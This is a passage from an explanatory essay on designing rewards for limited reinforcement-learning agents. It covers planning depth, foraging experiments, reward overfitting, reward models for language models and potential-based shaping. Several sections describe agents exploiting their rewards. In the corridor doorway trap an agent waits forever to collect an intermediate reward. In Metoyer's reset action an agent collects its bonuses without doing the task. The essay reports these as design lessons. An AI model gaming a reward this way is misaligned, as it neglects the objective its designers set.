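The agent leaves if r is below 0.33 and reaches the goal in a total of 6 steps, the fewest possible. If r is above 0.33, it stays, and because it faces the same comparison at every step, it never reaches the goal.

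An agent that looks six steps ahead can plan a path to the goal from the start and reaches it in 6 steps without help. The doorway reward can only harm this agent, and a much smaller reward is enough to do so. At the doorway, leaving at once is still worth 0.9801, but waiting one step and then leaving is worth r + γ³ = r + 0.9703, so waiting is better once r exceeds about 0.0098. The agent's best plan is then to wait three steps and leave, but it replans after the first step, and each new plan also begins with three steps of waiting, so it never leaves.

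The short-sighted agent can still reach the goal with a larger doorway reward because its three-step plans are too short to both collect at the doorway and reach the goal. It would have to give up the goal's reward of 1 to collect 3r, whereas the far-sighted agent can plan to get both. With r = 0.1, the short-sighted agent reaches the goal in 6 steps and the far-sighted agent never does. A reward of 0.005 would work for both.

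The same calculation for other planning depths gives the average number of steps to the goal:

| Steps the agent looks ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 63 | 46 | 32 | 21 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| With the best doorway reward | 63 | 46 | 32 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An agent that looks no steps ahead acts at random under any reward. One that looks one or two steps ahead cannot see the goal from the doorway, so any positive r keeps it there and the best value of r is 0. The gain from a different reward is largest at depth 3, which is just enough for the agent to see the doorway from the start and the goal from the doorway. The gain shrinks to zero as the planning depth grows further.

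Badly chosen intermediate rewards can make a limited planner miss a prize of any size. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), which analyses planning by agents built on language models, proves this for planners that keep only the B highest-scoring partial plans. If the one first move that leads to the prize has an intermediate score of 0, and B + 1 other first moves each score 1 but lead nowhere, the planner fills its list with those other moves. It discards the good move and ends with nothing.

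An agent whose only limit is planning depth doesn't need a new goal. Sorg shows that it does just as well if it adds a correct estimate of the reward still to come to the end of each plan. In the corridor, a square d steps from the goal is worth γ^(d−1). An agent that looks three steps ahead and adds this value for the square where each plan ends will walk straight to the goal, with no reward for the doorway. However, the designer has to supply these values or the agent has to learn them.

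### Looking for worms

Sorg and colleagues tested planning depth on a 3 × 3 grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the rows connect only on the left. A worm lies at one of the three dead ends. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two. Moves never fail, and the agent sees where the worm is. It learns a model of the world by counting how often each outcome follows each action, and plans with that model.

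The objective is the average number of worms per step over a very long run, so the agent's learning speed hardly matters. The planner also compares plans of equal length, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect which plan it chooses. This avoids an ambiguity in the Boxes and Hungry-Thirsty results, where part of the gain came from rewards that made a Q-learner's starting estimates optimistic.

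In the worst case, the agent has to look eight steps ahead. It walks two squares out of one corridor, two squares down and two squares into another corridor, then eats, and gets the reward one step later. An agent with a shorter planning depth sometimes finds no reward in any plan and moves at random, like the agent in the corridor.

Besides eating, the experimenters let the reward depend on *inverse recency*, defined as

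1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. Repeating an action immediately gives 0. An action last taken two steps ago gives 0.5, and one last taken ten steps ago gives 0.9. With a positive weight on this feature, an agent that sees no worm within reach goes wherever it has not been lately.

For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights and then ran the agent 200 times for 200,000 steps each. At depth 0 the agent acted at random whatever its reward. At depths 8 and 9 the objective reward produced the best possible behaviour. At the depths in between, the best reward helped a great deal, and in some cases an agent using it did at least as well as one that used the objective reward and planned two steps further ahead. The gain rises and then falls with planning depth, as in the corridor, and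 Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limit.

### Worms the agent cannot see

In the next experiment, the agent can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees the worm only when standing on the same square. It also has no memory of where it has searched since its last meal. Its model treats what it sees now as the whole state of the world. This is wrong because a corridor it has just found empty will stay empty until it eats somewhere else.

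Singh and colleagues counted worms over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, and Sorg and colleagues measured the rate over 200,000 steps:

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on inverse recency | Worms per 10,000-step lifetime | Worms per step, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0.0060 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 | 0.0745 |
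| Planner that remembers where it has searched | – | – | – | 0.1153 |

The agent with the objective reward did far worse than an agent acting at random, probably because of how its model was designed. At first the agent knows of no way to get food, so all its plans look equally good and it wanders until it happens to find and eat a worm. Its model then gives some probability of finding a worm at that dead end, so it keeps returning there. But the worm moves only when the agent eats it, and never reappears at the place of the last meal, so the agent keeps checking the one place where the worm cannot be. Each failure lowers the estimated probability without bringing it to zero, while the model initially predicts that untried actions do nothing, so returning still looks better than trying something new. In the long run the agent ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps,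 which is consistent with this explanation.

Inverse recency breaks the cycle because the reward for checking the same dead end again is low and the reward for going elsewhere keeps rising. The agent's model still wrongly predicts worms in places it has just searched, but the weight on recency is large enough to override the prediction. The agent patrols the corridors and eats when it reaches a worm.

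If a typical action was last taken ten steps earlier, only about 1% of the agent's reward comes from eating worms, the only thing its designer cares about. At 0.0745 meals per step, eating contributes about 0.147 × 0.0745 = 0.011 of reward per step, while inverse recency contributes 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89. Eating still needs some weight, because without it the agent would have no particular reason to eat a worm it was standing on.

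A planner that keeps track of the corridors it has searched catches a worm about every 9 steps, compared with every 13 for the agent with the best reward. The changed goal makes up for most of the missing memory.

### Places the agent cannot model

Some agents have a model that is accurate in most places and wrong in a few. Sorg and colleagues built two small worlds in which the agent's model has this fault. In each world, the agent plans without a depth limit, and an ordinary move does not go as intended with probability 0.1.

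In Dark Room, worms appear alternately in the top right and bottom right corners. The shortest path between the corners goes through a dark room two squares long. The agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both squares, so its model treats them as one place with exits at either end. An agent that enters at the top and walks back out expects to emerge at the bottom some of the time. Instead, it emerges at the top, goes back in and tries again.

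In Windy, a fan in the bottom middle square blows away from the worm. An agent on that square gets pushed back with probability 0.95. Its model predicts where the agent will land without using the worm's position, so it combines winds from opposite directions. With the objective reward, the agent keeps trying to push past the fan when walking around it would be faster.

The experimenters let the reward depend on a new feature based on the model's recent errors. For each outcome the model predicts, the agent records an error of 1 − p if the outcome happens and −p if it doesn't, where p is the probability the model gave it. The agent keeps a running average of these errors and squares it. Averaging before squaring helps distinguish chance from an inaccurate model, because errors due to chance tend to cancel out. If a move succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts this, the error is 0.1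 on nine moves out of ten and −0.9 on the tenth, which averages to zero. If the model gives an even chance to each exit of the dark room and the agent comes out at the top five times in a row, the error for the top exit is 0.5 every time and the average grows.

A new agent's model is poor everywhere, and a penalty for the model's errors might, by itself, stop the agent from ever improving it. So the reward could also include a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. The bonus would be roughly 1/(n + 1) after n attempts, so it would shrink with experience.

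The results, in worms per step over 200,000 steps, were:

| Reward | Eating | Model error | Rarely tried actions | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
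| Best route that avoids the trouble spot | – | – | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The best reward cut the time between worms from about 72 steps to 11 in Dark Room and from 30 to 12 in Windy, and both agents learned to take the longer route.

An unlimited agent would act differently in Dark Room. If it remembered which end it came in by, it would probably walk straight through the dark. Sorg makes this point when explaining why the last row is only a lower bound on the best possible score there. The best reward steers the agent towards behaviour it can manage rather than an ideal it would try and fail to reach.

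The rewards also transferred between the two worlds. The reward tuned for Windy did as well in Dark Room as Dark Room's own, and Dark Room's reward did only 3% worse in Windy. A penalty for visiting squares where the model fails is not specific to darkness or wind, so it can carry over to any world where the same agent has the same trouble. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration, and it is a weak test because the two foraging worlds are similar and the planner is the same.

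In all the foraging experiments, the researchers built an environment that exposed a known weakness in the agent and included a feature in the search that they expected to offset it. They correctly predicted the signs of the weights, and the search found their sizes. The results show that a changed goal can make up for each of these limits, but they do not show how often an agent's limits and the available features will match so well.

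### Swinging an arm

Sorg and colleagues tested the idea on Acrobot, a standard test problem they had not designed. A robot arm with two links hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent can apply torque only at the elbow. The agent has to swing the tip up to one link's length above the fixed joint. The score is the number of steps it takes to do this 50 times, so lower is better.

The agent is a Q-learner that cannot keep a separate estimate for every state of the arm, because joint angles and velocities vary continuously. It divides each angle and velocity into k intervals and pools what it learns about states that fall in the same intervals. With a small k, the agent applies each thing it learns to more states but can't distinguish as many of them, and it isn't clear in advance which k is best.

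The reward could combine a constant with the height of the tip, which ranges from −1 when the arm hangs straight down to 1 when it points straight up. The goal is at 0.5. The best reward found was about −0.1 + height at every resolution k. It beat the objective reward, a constant −1 per step, except at k = 2, where the estimates were too coarse for the agent to use height. At many values of k, changing the reward improved the score more than changing k did.

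This reward contains the same trap as the doorway. Once the tip is above 0.1, every step adds to the agent's total, and this agent does not discount later rewards. A controller that could hold the tip just below the line would therefore collect reward forever and never finish. Such a policy may not exist, and the learner did not find one in 50 episodes. Height was a good goal for an agent of this ability, but a much better controller might have exploited it.

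### Rewards for states and rewards for history

The doorway, the height of the arm, an open box and quenched thirst are conditions of the world or the agent's body on the way to the objective. To reward them, a designer has to know the environment, since a bonus for doorways is useless if the route has none. Inverse recency and model error depend on the agent's own past, so an agent can compute them in any environment, but the designer has to know the agent's weaknesses to choose them.

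| Limit on the agent | Reward that offset it | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Life too short to learn the whole chain | Open boxes, quenched thirst | State |
| Coarse estimates and few episodes | Height of the arm's tip | State |
| Short planning depth | Inverse recency | History |
| Unseen food and no memory of the search | Inverse recency | History |
| A model that is wrong in some places | Penalty for model error, small bonus for rarely tried actions | History |
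| Planning that ignores the value of information | Bonus for uncertainty | History and prior beliefs |

The reward in the last row comes from *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012), which derives it from a theory of the agent's limit. An ideal learner would consider every world it might be in and plan for what it will find out, but this takes too much computation for all but tiny problems. A planner that needs less computation averages the possible worlds into one and plans for that.

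The average leaves out the value of learning how the world works. Suppose a lever gives a reward of either 1 on every pull or −2 on every pull, with equal probability, and the agent has time for 100 pulls. The average reward per pull is −0.5, so a planner that uses only the average never touches the lever. The ideal learner pulls once and stops if it loses, for an expected gain of ½ × 100 − ½ × 2 = 49. A bonus proportional to the agent's uncertainty makes the simpler planner pull too, and the bonus disappears after the first pull because there is nothing left to learn. If the bonus is the right size, there is a guaranteed limit on how long the planner takes to behave nearly as well as it should.

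How long a reward for exploring should last depends on the limit it offsets. An agent needs to pull an unchanging lever only once, so the bonus should fade. The worm moves after every meal, so the foraging agent has to keep exploring all its life. Sorg and colleagues point out that earlier work on exploration bonuses aimed to make agents settle quickly into a fixed pattern of behaviour, which would be a mistake for the foraging agent.

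Rewards that depend on an agent's history can also distract it. *Variance-Based Rewards* compares its variance bonus with a more common bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action, in a game where the agent hunts a monster through a cave. When the common bonus was large, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions such as turning in circles, from which it learned nothing about the cave. That bonus shrinks so slowly that the hundredth turn still earns a tenth of the reward for the first. The variance bonus worked well over a wide range of sizes because turning in circles doesn't change the agent's uncertainty about the cave.

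### Better rewards or better planners

A designer could put effort into improving the planner instead of finding a reward, and the 2010 experiments don't count the effort of the search in their comparison. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) distinguish two claims in *Strong Mitigation*. *Weak mitigation* means that a reward exists with which the limited agent does better. *Strong mitigation* means that the agent does better even when it has to find the reward itself, using computing time it could have spent on planning.

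The test used a larger foraging world, with three corridors on a 5 × 3 grid. Food worth 0.01 is always available at every dead end, and food worth 1 appears at one dead end at a time. Some agents spent all their time planning for the objective reward, from 3 to 11 steps ahead. Others spent part of it adjusting their own reward as they went, either by trying out a fixed list of reward functions or by a gradient method. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, agents did better by planning less deeply and learning a reward. With more time, agents that planned more deeply for the objective reward did better, and at depth 11 they behaved optimally.

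In the board game Othello, no practical planner comes close to optimal play. Bratman and colleagues tested agents that learned a reward for the pieces on each square. With the same planning settings, these agents took up to about twice as long per move as agents that used the objective reward, but they still did better when both had equal time per move. The learning agents had 30,000 games against one fixed opponent to adjust their rewards, while the others planned each move afresh and carried nothing over between games. Part of the advantage may therefore come from learning of any kind rather than from changing the goal.

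## How closely is the best reward tied to one agent, lifetime and environment?

A reward that makes up for an agent's limits can do harm once those limits change. In the corridor, a doorway reward that got a short-sighted planner to the goal kept a far-sighted one from ever reaching it. Sorg studied this dependence more closely in a simulated world called Fish-or-Bait, searching for a new best reward each time the agent's lifetime changed.

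### Fish-or-Bait

The world is a 6 × 6 grid with barriers and endless supplies of worms in the top right corner and fish in the bottom right. The agent can step in four directions, pick up a worm, or eat. At the worms, it can eat one on every step. To catch a fish, it has to arrive carrying a worm, and it can carry only one at a time. If it eats the worm on the way, it has to go back for another.

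A fish adds 1 to the score and a worm adds 0.04. Lifetimes run from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The agent is a Q-learner whose estimates start at zero and which acts at random on one step in ten. Its reward can depend only on whether it has just eaten a fish, a worm or nothing. Sorg tried 39 numbers between −1 and 1 for each of these three outcomes, or 59,319 combinations. For comparison, Sorg looked for the best objective reward at each lifetime by adding the same constant to the scores for a fish, a worm and nothing (1, 0.04 and 0). The constant changes how much a Q-learner explores, but the reward for a fish remains 0.96 higher than the reward for a worm.

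With the optimal reward, agents lived on worms at lifetimes up to 25,000 steps and on fish from 26,000. With the best objective reward, they lived on fish only from 40,000. Agents with the optimal reward scored higher at every lifetime. Their lead was small at lifetimes below 26,000 steps, then grew quickly and levelled off at about 450 points from 40,000 steps on.

Eating worms is easy to learn and brings in about 0.04 per step almost from the start. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn, even with the optimal reward, and brings in very little until then. If learning takes t steps and fishing then earns r per step, an agent that lives for L steps does better by fishing when

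r(L − t) > 0.04L, which means L > rt / (r − 0.04).

With t = 12,000 and a switch at 26,000, r is about 0.074, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. At that rate, the lead of 450 points equals about 6,000 steps of fishing, which suggests that agents with the objective reward needed about 18,000 steps to learn. Putting t = 18,000 into the formula gives a switch at about 39,000 steps, close to the 40,000 that Sorg found. A reward that saves 6,000 steps of learning therefore makes the switch happen more than twice that many steps earlier.

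The agent's own settings also affect how long its life has to be before the optimal reward favours fishing. Sorg found that the more often the agent acts at random, the longer this lifetime has to be. Eating is one of six actions, so an agent that acts at random on a tenth of its steps has about a 10% chance of accidentally eating its worm during a six-step walk. If it acts at random on half of its steps, the chance is about 41%.

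Sorg points out that a lifetime of 20,000 steps can be part of the designer's objective, if the designer stops counting meals after step 20,000, or part of the environment, if food stops being worth anything after that step. The best reward is the same in both cases.

### Punishing what the designer prefers

The rewards that won the search changed with the lifetime as follows:

| Lifetime in steps | Reward for a worm | Reward for a fish |
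|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Small and positive | Zero |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Large and positive | Large and negative |
| 26,000 and above | Large and negative | Large and positive |

In the middle row, the optimal reward ranks fish below worms and penalizes eating them, although the designer values a fish at 25 worms. At these lifetimes, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time left afterward to make the learning worthwhile. If fish brought a positive reward, an agent that happened to catch one might start learning to fish and lose thousands of steps of eating worms. The penalty keeps it eating worms. Above 26,000 steps, the optimal reward penalizes worms instead, to stop the agent from eating its bait.

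Adding a constant to every reward can't reverse a ranking, so a reward that ranks worms above fish expresses a different goal from the designer's. The change improved scores only slightly at these lifetimes, where agents with the best objective reward also ate worms. The large gains came at longer lifetimes, where the optimal reward ranks fish above worms, as the designer does.

Using a reward chosen for a different lifetime can lower the score far more. The best reward for 25,000 steps produces an agent that eats worms, and the best for 26,000 produces one that fishes. By the arithmetic above, the worm-eating agent would score about 480 in a life of 12,000 steps, and the fishing agent would score almost nothing. In a life of 50,000 steps, the worm-eating agent would score about 2,000 and the fishing agent about 2,800.

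### Rewards that fit one learning algorithm

Designers seldom search as thoroughly as Sorg did. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They usually do this with one algorithm and one group of settings, so the reward may suit those and little else. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. Write J₁(R) for the average score of reward R under the conditions in which the designer tuned it, and J(R) for its average over all the conditions in which someone might use it. R is overfitted if there is another reward R′ such that

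J₁(R) > J₁(R′) but J(R) < J(R′).

To see how much the conditions matter, they ranked their 5,196 Hungry-Thirsty rewards by score under one setting of Q-learning and again under another, then compared the two rankings. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the rankings agree on the order of every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a τ of 0.07. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 54% of pairs in the same order. Changing the learning rate gave a τ of 0.11. Comparing four algorithms on 107 rewards gave values between −0.08 and 0.25.

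One reward gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With this reward, the agent averaged about 94,000 meals across 1,000 runs when γ = 0.8 but only about 13,000 when γ = 0.99. A likely reason is that the exploration caused by optimistic starting estimates takes much longer to wear off with γ = 0.99, where a steady reward of −1 adds up to −100, than with γ = 0.8, where it adds up to −5.

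Chance probably explains some of the disagreement between rankings, because each score averaged only ten runs. Another reward averaged 232,055 meals over ten runs with DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, but only about 139,000 over 30 further runs. The difference between the algorithms was still large in the further runs, where the same reward averaged about 15,000 meals with A2C.

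Many of the 30 people who wrote Hungry-Thirsty rewards by hand for Booth and colleagues also overfitted them. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They tried about four rewards on average. The researchers then tested all of these rewards with standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if another of that participant's rewards beat it by more than 20,000 meals (four per 200-step episode) on at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy arrangements, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them dropped a reward that earned 138,092 meals with DDQN and submitted one that earned 1,031.

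This criterion is easy to meet, because participants were trying to do well with an algorithm they chose, and a reward that suits that algorithm can still lose on one of three others. But losing on other algorithms matters a great deal to anyone who reuses the reward, for instance to compare a new algorithm with the one the reward was tuned on. Booth and colleagues recommend writing down two rewards, one to define the task and one as a setting of the learner. These correspond to what Sorg calls the designer's objective and the agent's reward.

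### Language models

Language models also differ in which rewards help them. Developers often train a language model by having it write answers, scoring them with a second network called a reward model, and making high-scoring answers more likely. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that no reward model is best for every language model.

A model learns slowly when its likely answers all get nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues show that training time grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance. Suppose a reward gives 1 for answer A and 0 for anything else. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for a model that writes A 30% of the time, but about 0.0001 for a model that writes A once in 10,000 attempts. The second model may often write B, which is just as good as A, and would learn quickly from a reward for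 B. The proof that different models need different rewards assumes a simplified model that stores a separate probability for every answer. When Razin and colleagues trained real models from the Pythia and Llama families with four public reward models, the best reward model again differed between language models.

Reward models therefore can't be ranked once and for all by how accurately they judge answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test, tended to improve language models less.

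Even random rewards can improve some models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. The training algorithm may have strengthened a useful behavior Qwen already had, such as reasoning in code, or Qwen's earlier training data may have included the test problems.

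*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the learner's effect by comparing two versions of one OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pre-training on 3.9 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and the other from 5 billion tokens later. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, but the results differed. The range of training prompts also matters. In the controlled experiments of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), random rewards on a broad range of prompts destroyed much of the model's ability.

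The best reward also depends on how long training lasts, as it did in Fish-or-Bait. Razin and colleagues used a high-quality reward model to stand in for the designer's true objective. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on some less accurate reward models raised the true score faster than training on the true score itself. With more training, these gains levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

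*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise and fall when language models reward themselves, for example for giving the answer most of their attempts agree on. These rewards strengthen whatever the model already favours. This helps at first if the favoured answers are mostly right, but all the methods tested eventually failed, and when they failed depended more on the model than on the details of the method. Small training sets prevented the collapse, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also finds that the collapse depends on the number of training problems.

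### A new task and a new action

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used an outer search to find a reward and then changed the environment. The agents act in MiniGrid, a collection of small worlds with keys, doors and boxes. They are rewarded for completing the task and also for reducing four "needs": to see something new, to pick something up, to drop something, and to open or close a door or open a box. Twelve numbers determine how much each need counts, how far an event reduces it and how fast it returns. Metoyer chose these numbers by evolutionary search on two tasks that both involve picking up a key and opening a door.

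Metoyer then trained new agents with the winning reward on a third task, which has several closed doors. The score is the agent's average success rate over all of training.

| Reward | Score on the new task | Agents that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Task plus a bonus for new views | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best reward from a random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Best reward from the evolutionary search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
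| Hand-designed, with events chosen for this task | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

So the evolved reward transferred to the new task, but did not work as well as one that a person had adapted to it. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that this is because the evolved reward credits only the first door an agent opens in each episode. That was enough in the original tasks, but in the new one the agent may open the wrong door first. The hand-designed reward transferred no better. On one of the original tasks, where it used general events instead of specially chosen ones, it scored 0.073, compared with 0.349 for the evolved reward.

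The second change was a new action that sets all four needs to zero without penalty. When Metoyer trained agents from scratch on one of the original tasks, the action cut their average success from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents with no extra reward had scored. An agent can collect at most 0.64 from its needs in an episode, and taking this action on the first step collects all of it. Picking up the key or opening the door then earns nothing extra, because those needs don't return until the next episode. The search never tested candidate rewards with this action available, so it couldn't favour those that resisted it.

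### Searching over more conditions

A designer who expects conditions to vary can include that variation in the search for a reward. The definition of an optimal reward already averages over environments, and the average can also cover different agents and lifetimes. In the corridor, a search that included both planners would have favoured a doorway reward small enough to suit each of them.

The reward that wins such a search may still do badly in some conditions. Suppose a Fish-or-Bait agent is equally likely to live for 12,000 or 50,000 steps, and the designer must choose between the two rewards from before. By the same arithmetic, the reward for eating worms averages (480 + 2,000)/2 = 1,240 and the reward for fishing about 2,800/2 = 1,400. The fishing reward wins, although it leaves a short-lived agent with almost nothing. A designer who wants every agent to do reasonably well has to score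 the rewards differently, for example by their worst result.

Metoyer's experiment gives some support for a broader search. The evolved reward and the winner of the random search did about equally well on the two tasks used for the search, but on the third task the evolved reward scored 0.457 and the other 0.298. Including the third task in the search would have given a reason to prefer the evolved reward. *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis, 2013) found that, among limited agents facing one task after another, those that reused reward functions from earlier tasks did substantially better than those using other methods, including one that reused earlier policies. Metoyer also cites Zheng and colleagues, whose neural-network rewards, trained over many lifetimes, also helped other kinds of agent.

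These results show that some rewards carry over to new conditions. Showing that breadth itself is the cause would require comparing a narrow search with a broad one on the same unseen conditions, with equal computing time for each. Equal time matters because a broader search has fewer runs to spend on each condition, which makes its scores noisier. Metoyer's search took 1,440 training runs, even though it tested each candidate on only two tasks, with three runs per task. When Metoyer retested the three best evolved rewards with ten new runs per task, their scores fell by 0.10 to 0.18. Bad luck in the new runs probably doesn't explain the drop, since the three best rewards from the random search scored higher than before.

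Metoyer recommends searching over tasks that differ in structure and including any exploit the designer can foresee, such as the reset, but this does not cover unforeseen exploits.

Designers can also accept that a reward suits only one agent and search again whenever the agent changes. Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward and the learner's other settings together, since a reward that is best for the old settings may be poor for the new ones. *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) searches for the reward and the robot's body together, because long legs may suit a reward for jumping and a low body may suit one for rolling. In eight simulated tasks, this joint search found more efficient robots than searches that changed only the body or only the reward. It also pushed harder for varied designs, though, so matching the reward to the body may not explain all of the gain.

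The agent also changes during training. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a procedure in which the designer chooses a new reward in each round of training to suit what the learner can do by then. No single reward has to work throughout training, but the designer has to keep solving the reward problem for as long as the agent is learning.

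## How does an optimal reward differ from shaping and learned value?

A designer who rewards an intermediate step risks getting an agent that collects the reward and neglects the objective. Potential-based shaping removes this risk by giving extra reward when the agent enters a favoured state and taking it back when the agent leaves. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that extra reward of this form never changes which policy is best. An optimal reward has no such guarantee, and in the foraging experiments it helped because it changed what the agent was trying to do.

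### Potential-based shaping

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to the objective. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Klassen's lecture slides on the proof, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), use a simplified version of the cyclist who rode in circles. Four states in a row lead to a goal worth 100, every other move has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the cyclist can go back and forth forever and earn more than the goal is worth. If the four states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still adds 3 but a move back subtracts 3, so the round trip totals −2, as it did without any bonus.

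The same cancellation happens on any route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted total of its extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, after discounting, contains −γΦ(s₁). The terms for every state between the first and the last cancel in this way, so the sum telescopes. Over a long lifetime γ^N shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent is already in s₀, so its actions can't affect this term. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

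Suppose the parcel robot has three states: the corridor, the doorway and the mail room, where a delivery earns 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0.2 for the corridor, 0.5 for the doorway and 0 for the mail room, moving from the corridor to the doorway adds 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 to the reward. Each step of waiting at the doorway subtracts 0.05, and entering the mail room subtracts 0.5. The table compares these potential-based rewards with an ordinary reward of 0.5 for every step that ends at the doorway.

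| Plan from the corridor | Delivery reward only | With shaping | With a doorway reward of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the mail room | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Wait one step at the doorway, then deliver | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.76 |
| Stay at the doorway forever | 0 | −0.20 | 5.00 |

Shaping subtracts the corridor's potential, 0.2, from the return of every plan, so going straight to the mail room is still the best plan. The doorway reward reverses the ranking of the plans, so going straight there is no longer the best.

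Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, will make a suboptimal policy look best in at least one environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still find other safe changes, such as the 0.005 doorway reward that suited both planners in the seven-square corridor.

When an episode ends, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) may not vanish, and an agent could then prefer to finish in a state with a high potential. Marek Grześ proposed in 2017 to fix this by setting the potential to zero at the last step, as Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) describe in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. This is why the mail room has a potential of 0.

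The best potential for speeding up learning is the value function. In the example, the true values are 0.9 for the corridor and 1 for the doorway. With those as potentials, the right move in each state brings a total reward of 0 and every other move brings less, so the robot can learn which move is right from the next reward alone. A designer who knew these values would hardly need a learning agent, but a rough estimate may be enough. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential.

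### The same help from better starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as changing its starting estimates. Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards based on a potential Φ and starts from estimates Q₀(s, a), while another receives no shaping and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If they go through the same experiences, they change their estimates by the same amount at every step.

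In the delivery example, suppose Q₀ is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. When the robot first moves from corridor to doorway, the shaped learner's estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The unshaped learner's estimate for the move starts at 0.2 and its estimate for the doorway is 0.5, so its new estimate for the move is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Both estimates for the move rise by 0.025. In general, the unshaped learner's correction includes γΦ(s′) from its estimate for the new state and −Φ(s) from its estimate for the old one, and these add up to the shaping reward.

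The two learners' estimates differ by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so both learners rank the actions identically. They therefore behave identically under any rule that depends only on differences between estimates in the same state, such as usually taking the action with the highest estimate and otherwise taking a random one.

The uniform penalties that made agents explore in Boxes are also a form of shaping, because with γ = 0.99, a potential of 1 in every state subtracts 0.01 from the reward at each step.

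Starting estimates lose their influence as the agent learns. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old estimate, so about 0.5% of the starting estimate remains after 50 updates. Some of its influence lasts longer because each new estimate also draws on estimates for neighbouring states, but that too disappears with enough experience.

Shaping can also slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when an agent's initial value estimates are too low, it may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. If the estimates start too high and actions are deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but their proof doesn't limit how long an agent takes to find it.

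### When the mail room closes

Suppose the robot has learned to deliver parcels, and then the mail room closes for good. Whether the robot keeps visiting the doorway depends on why it went there before.

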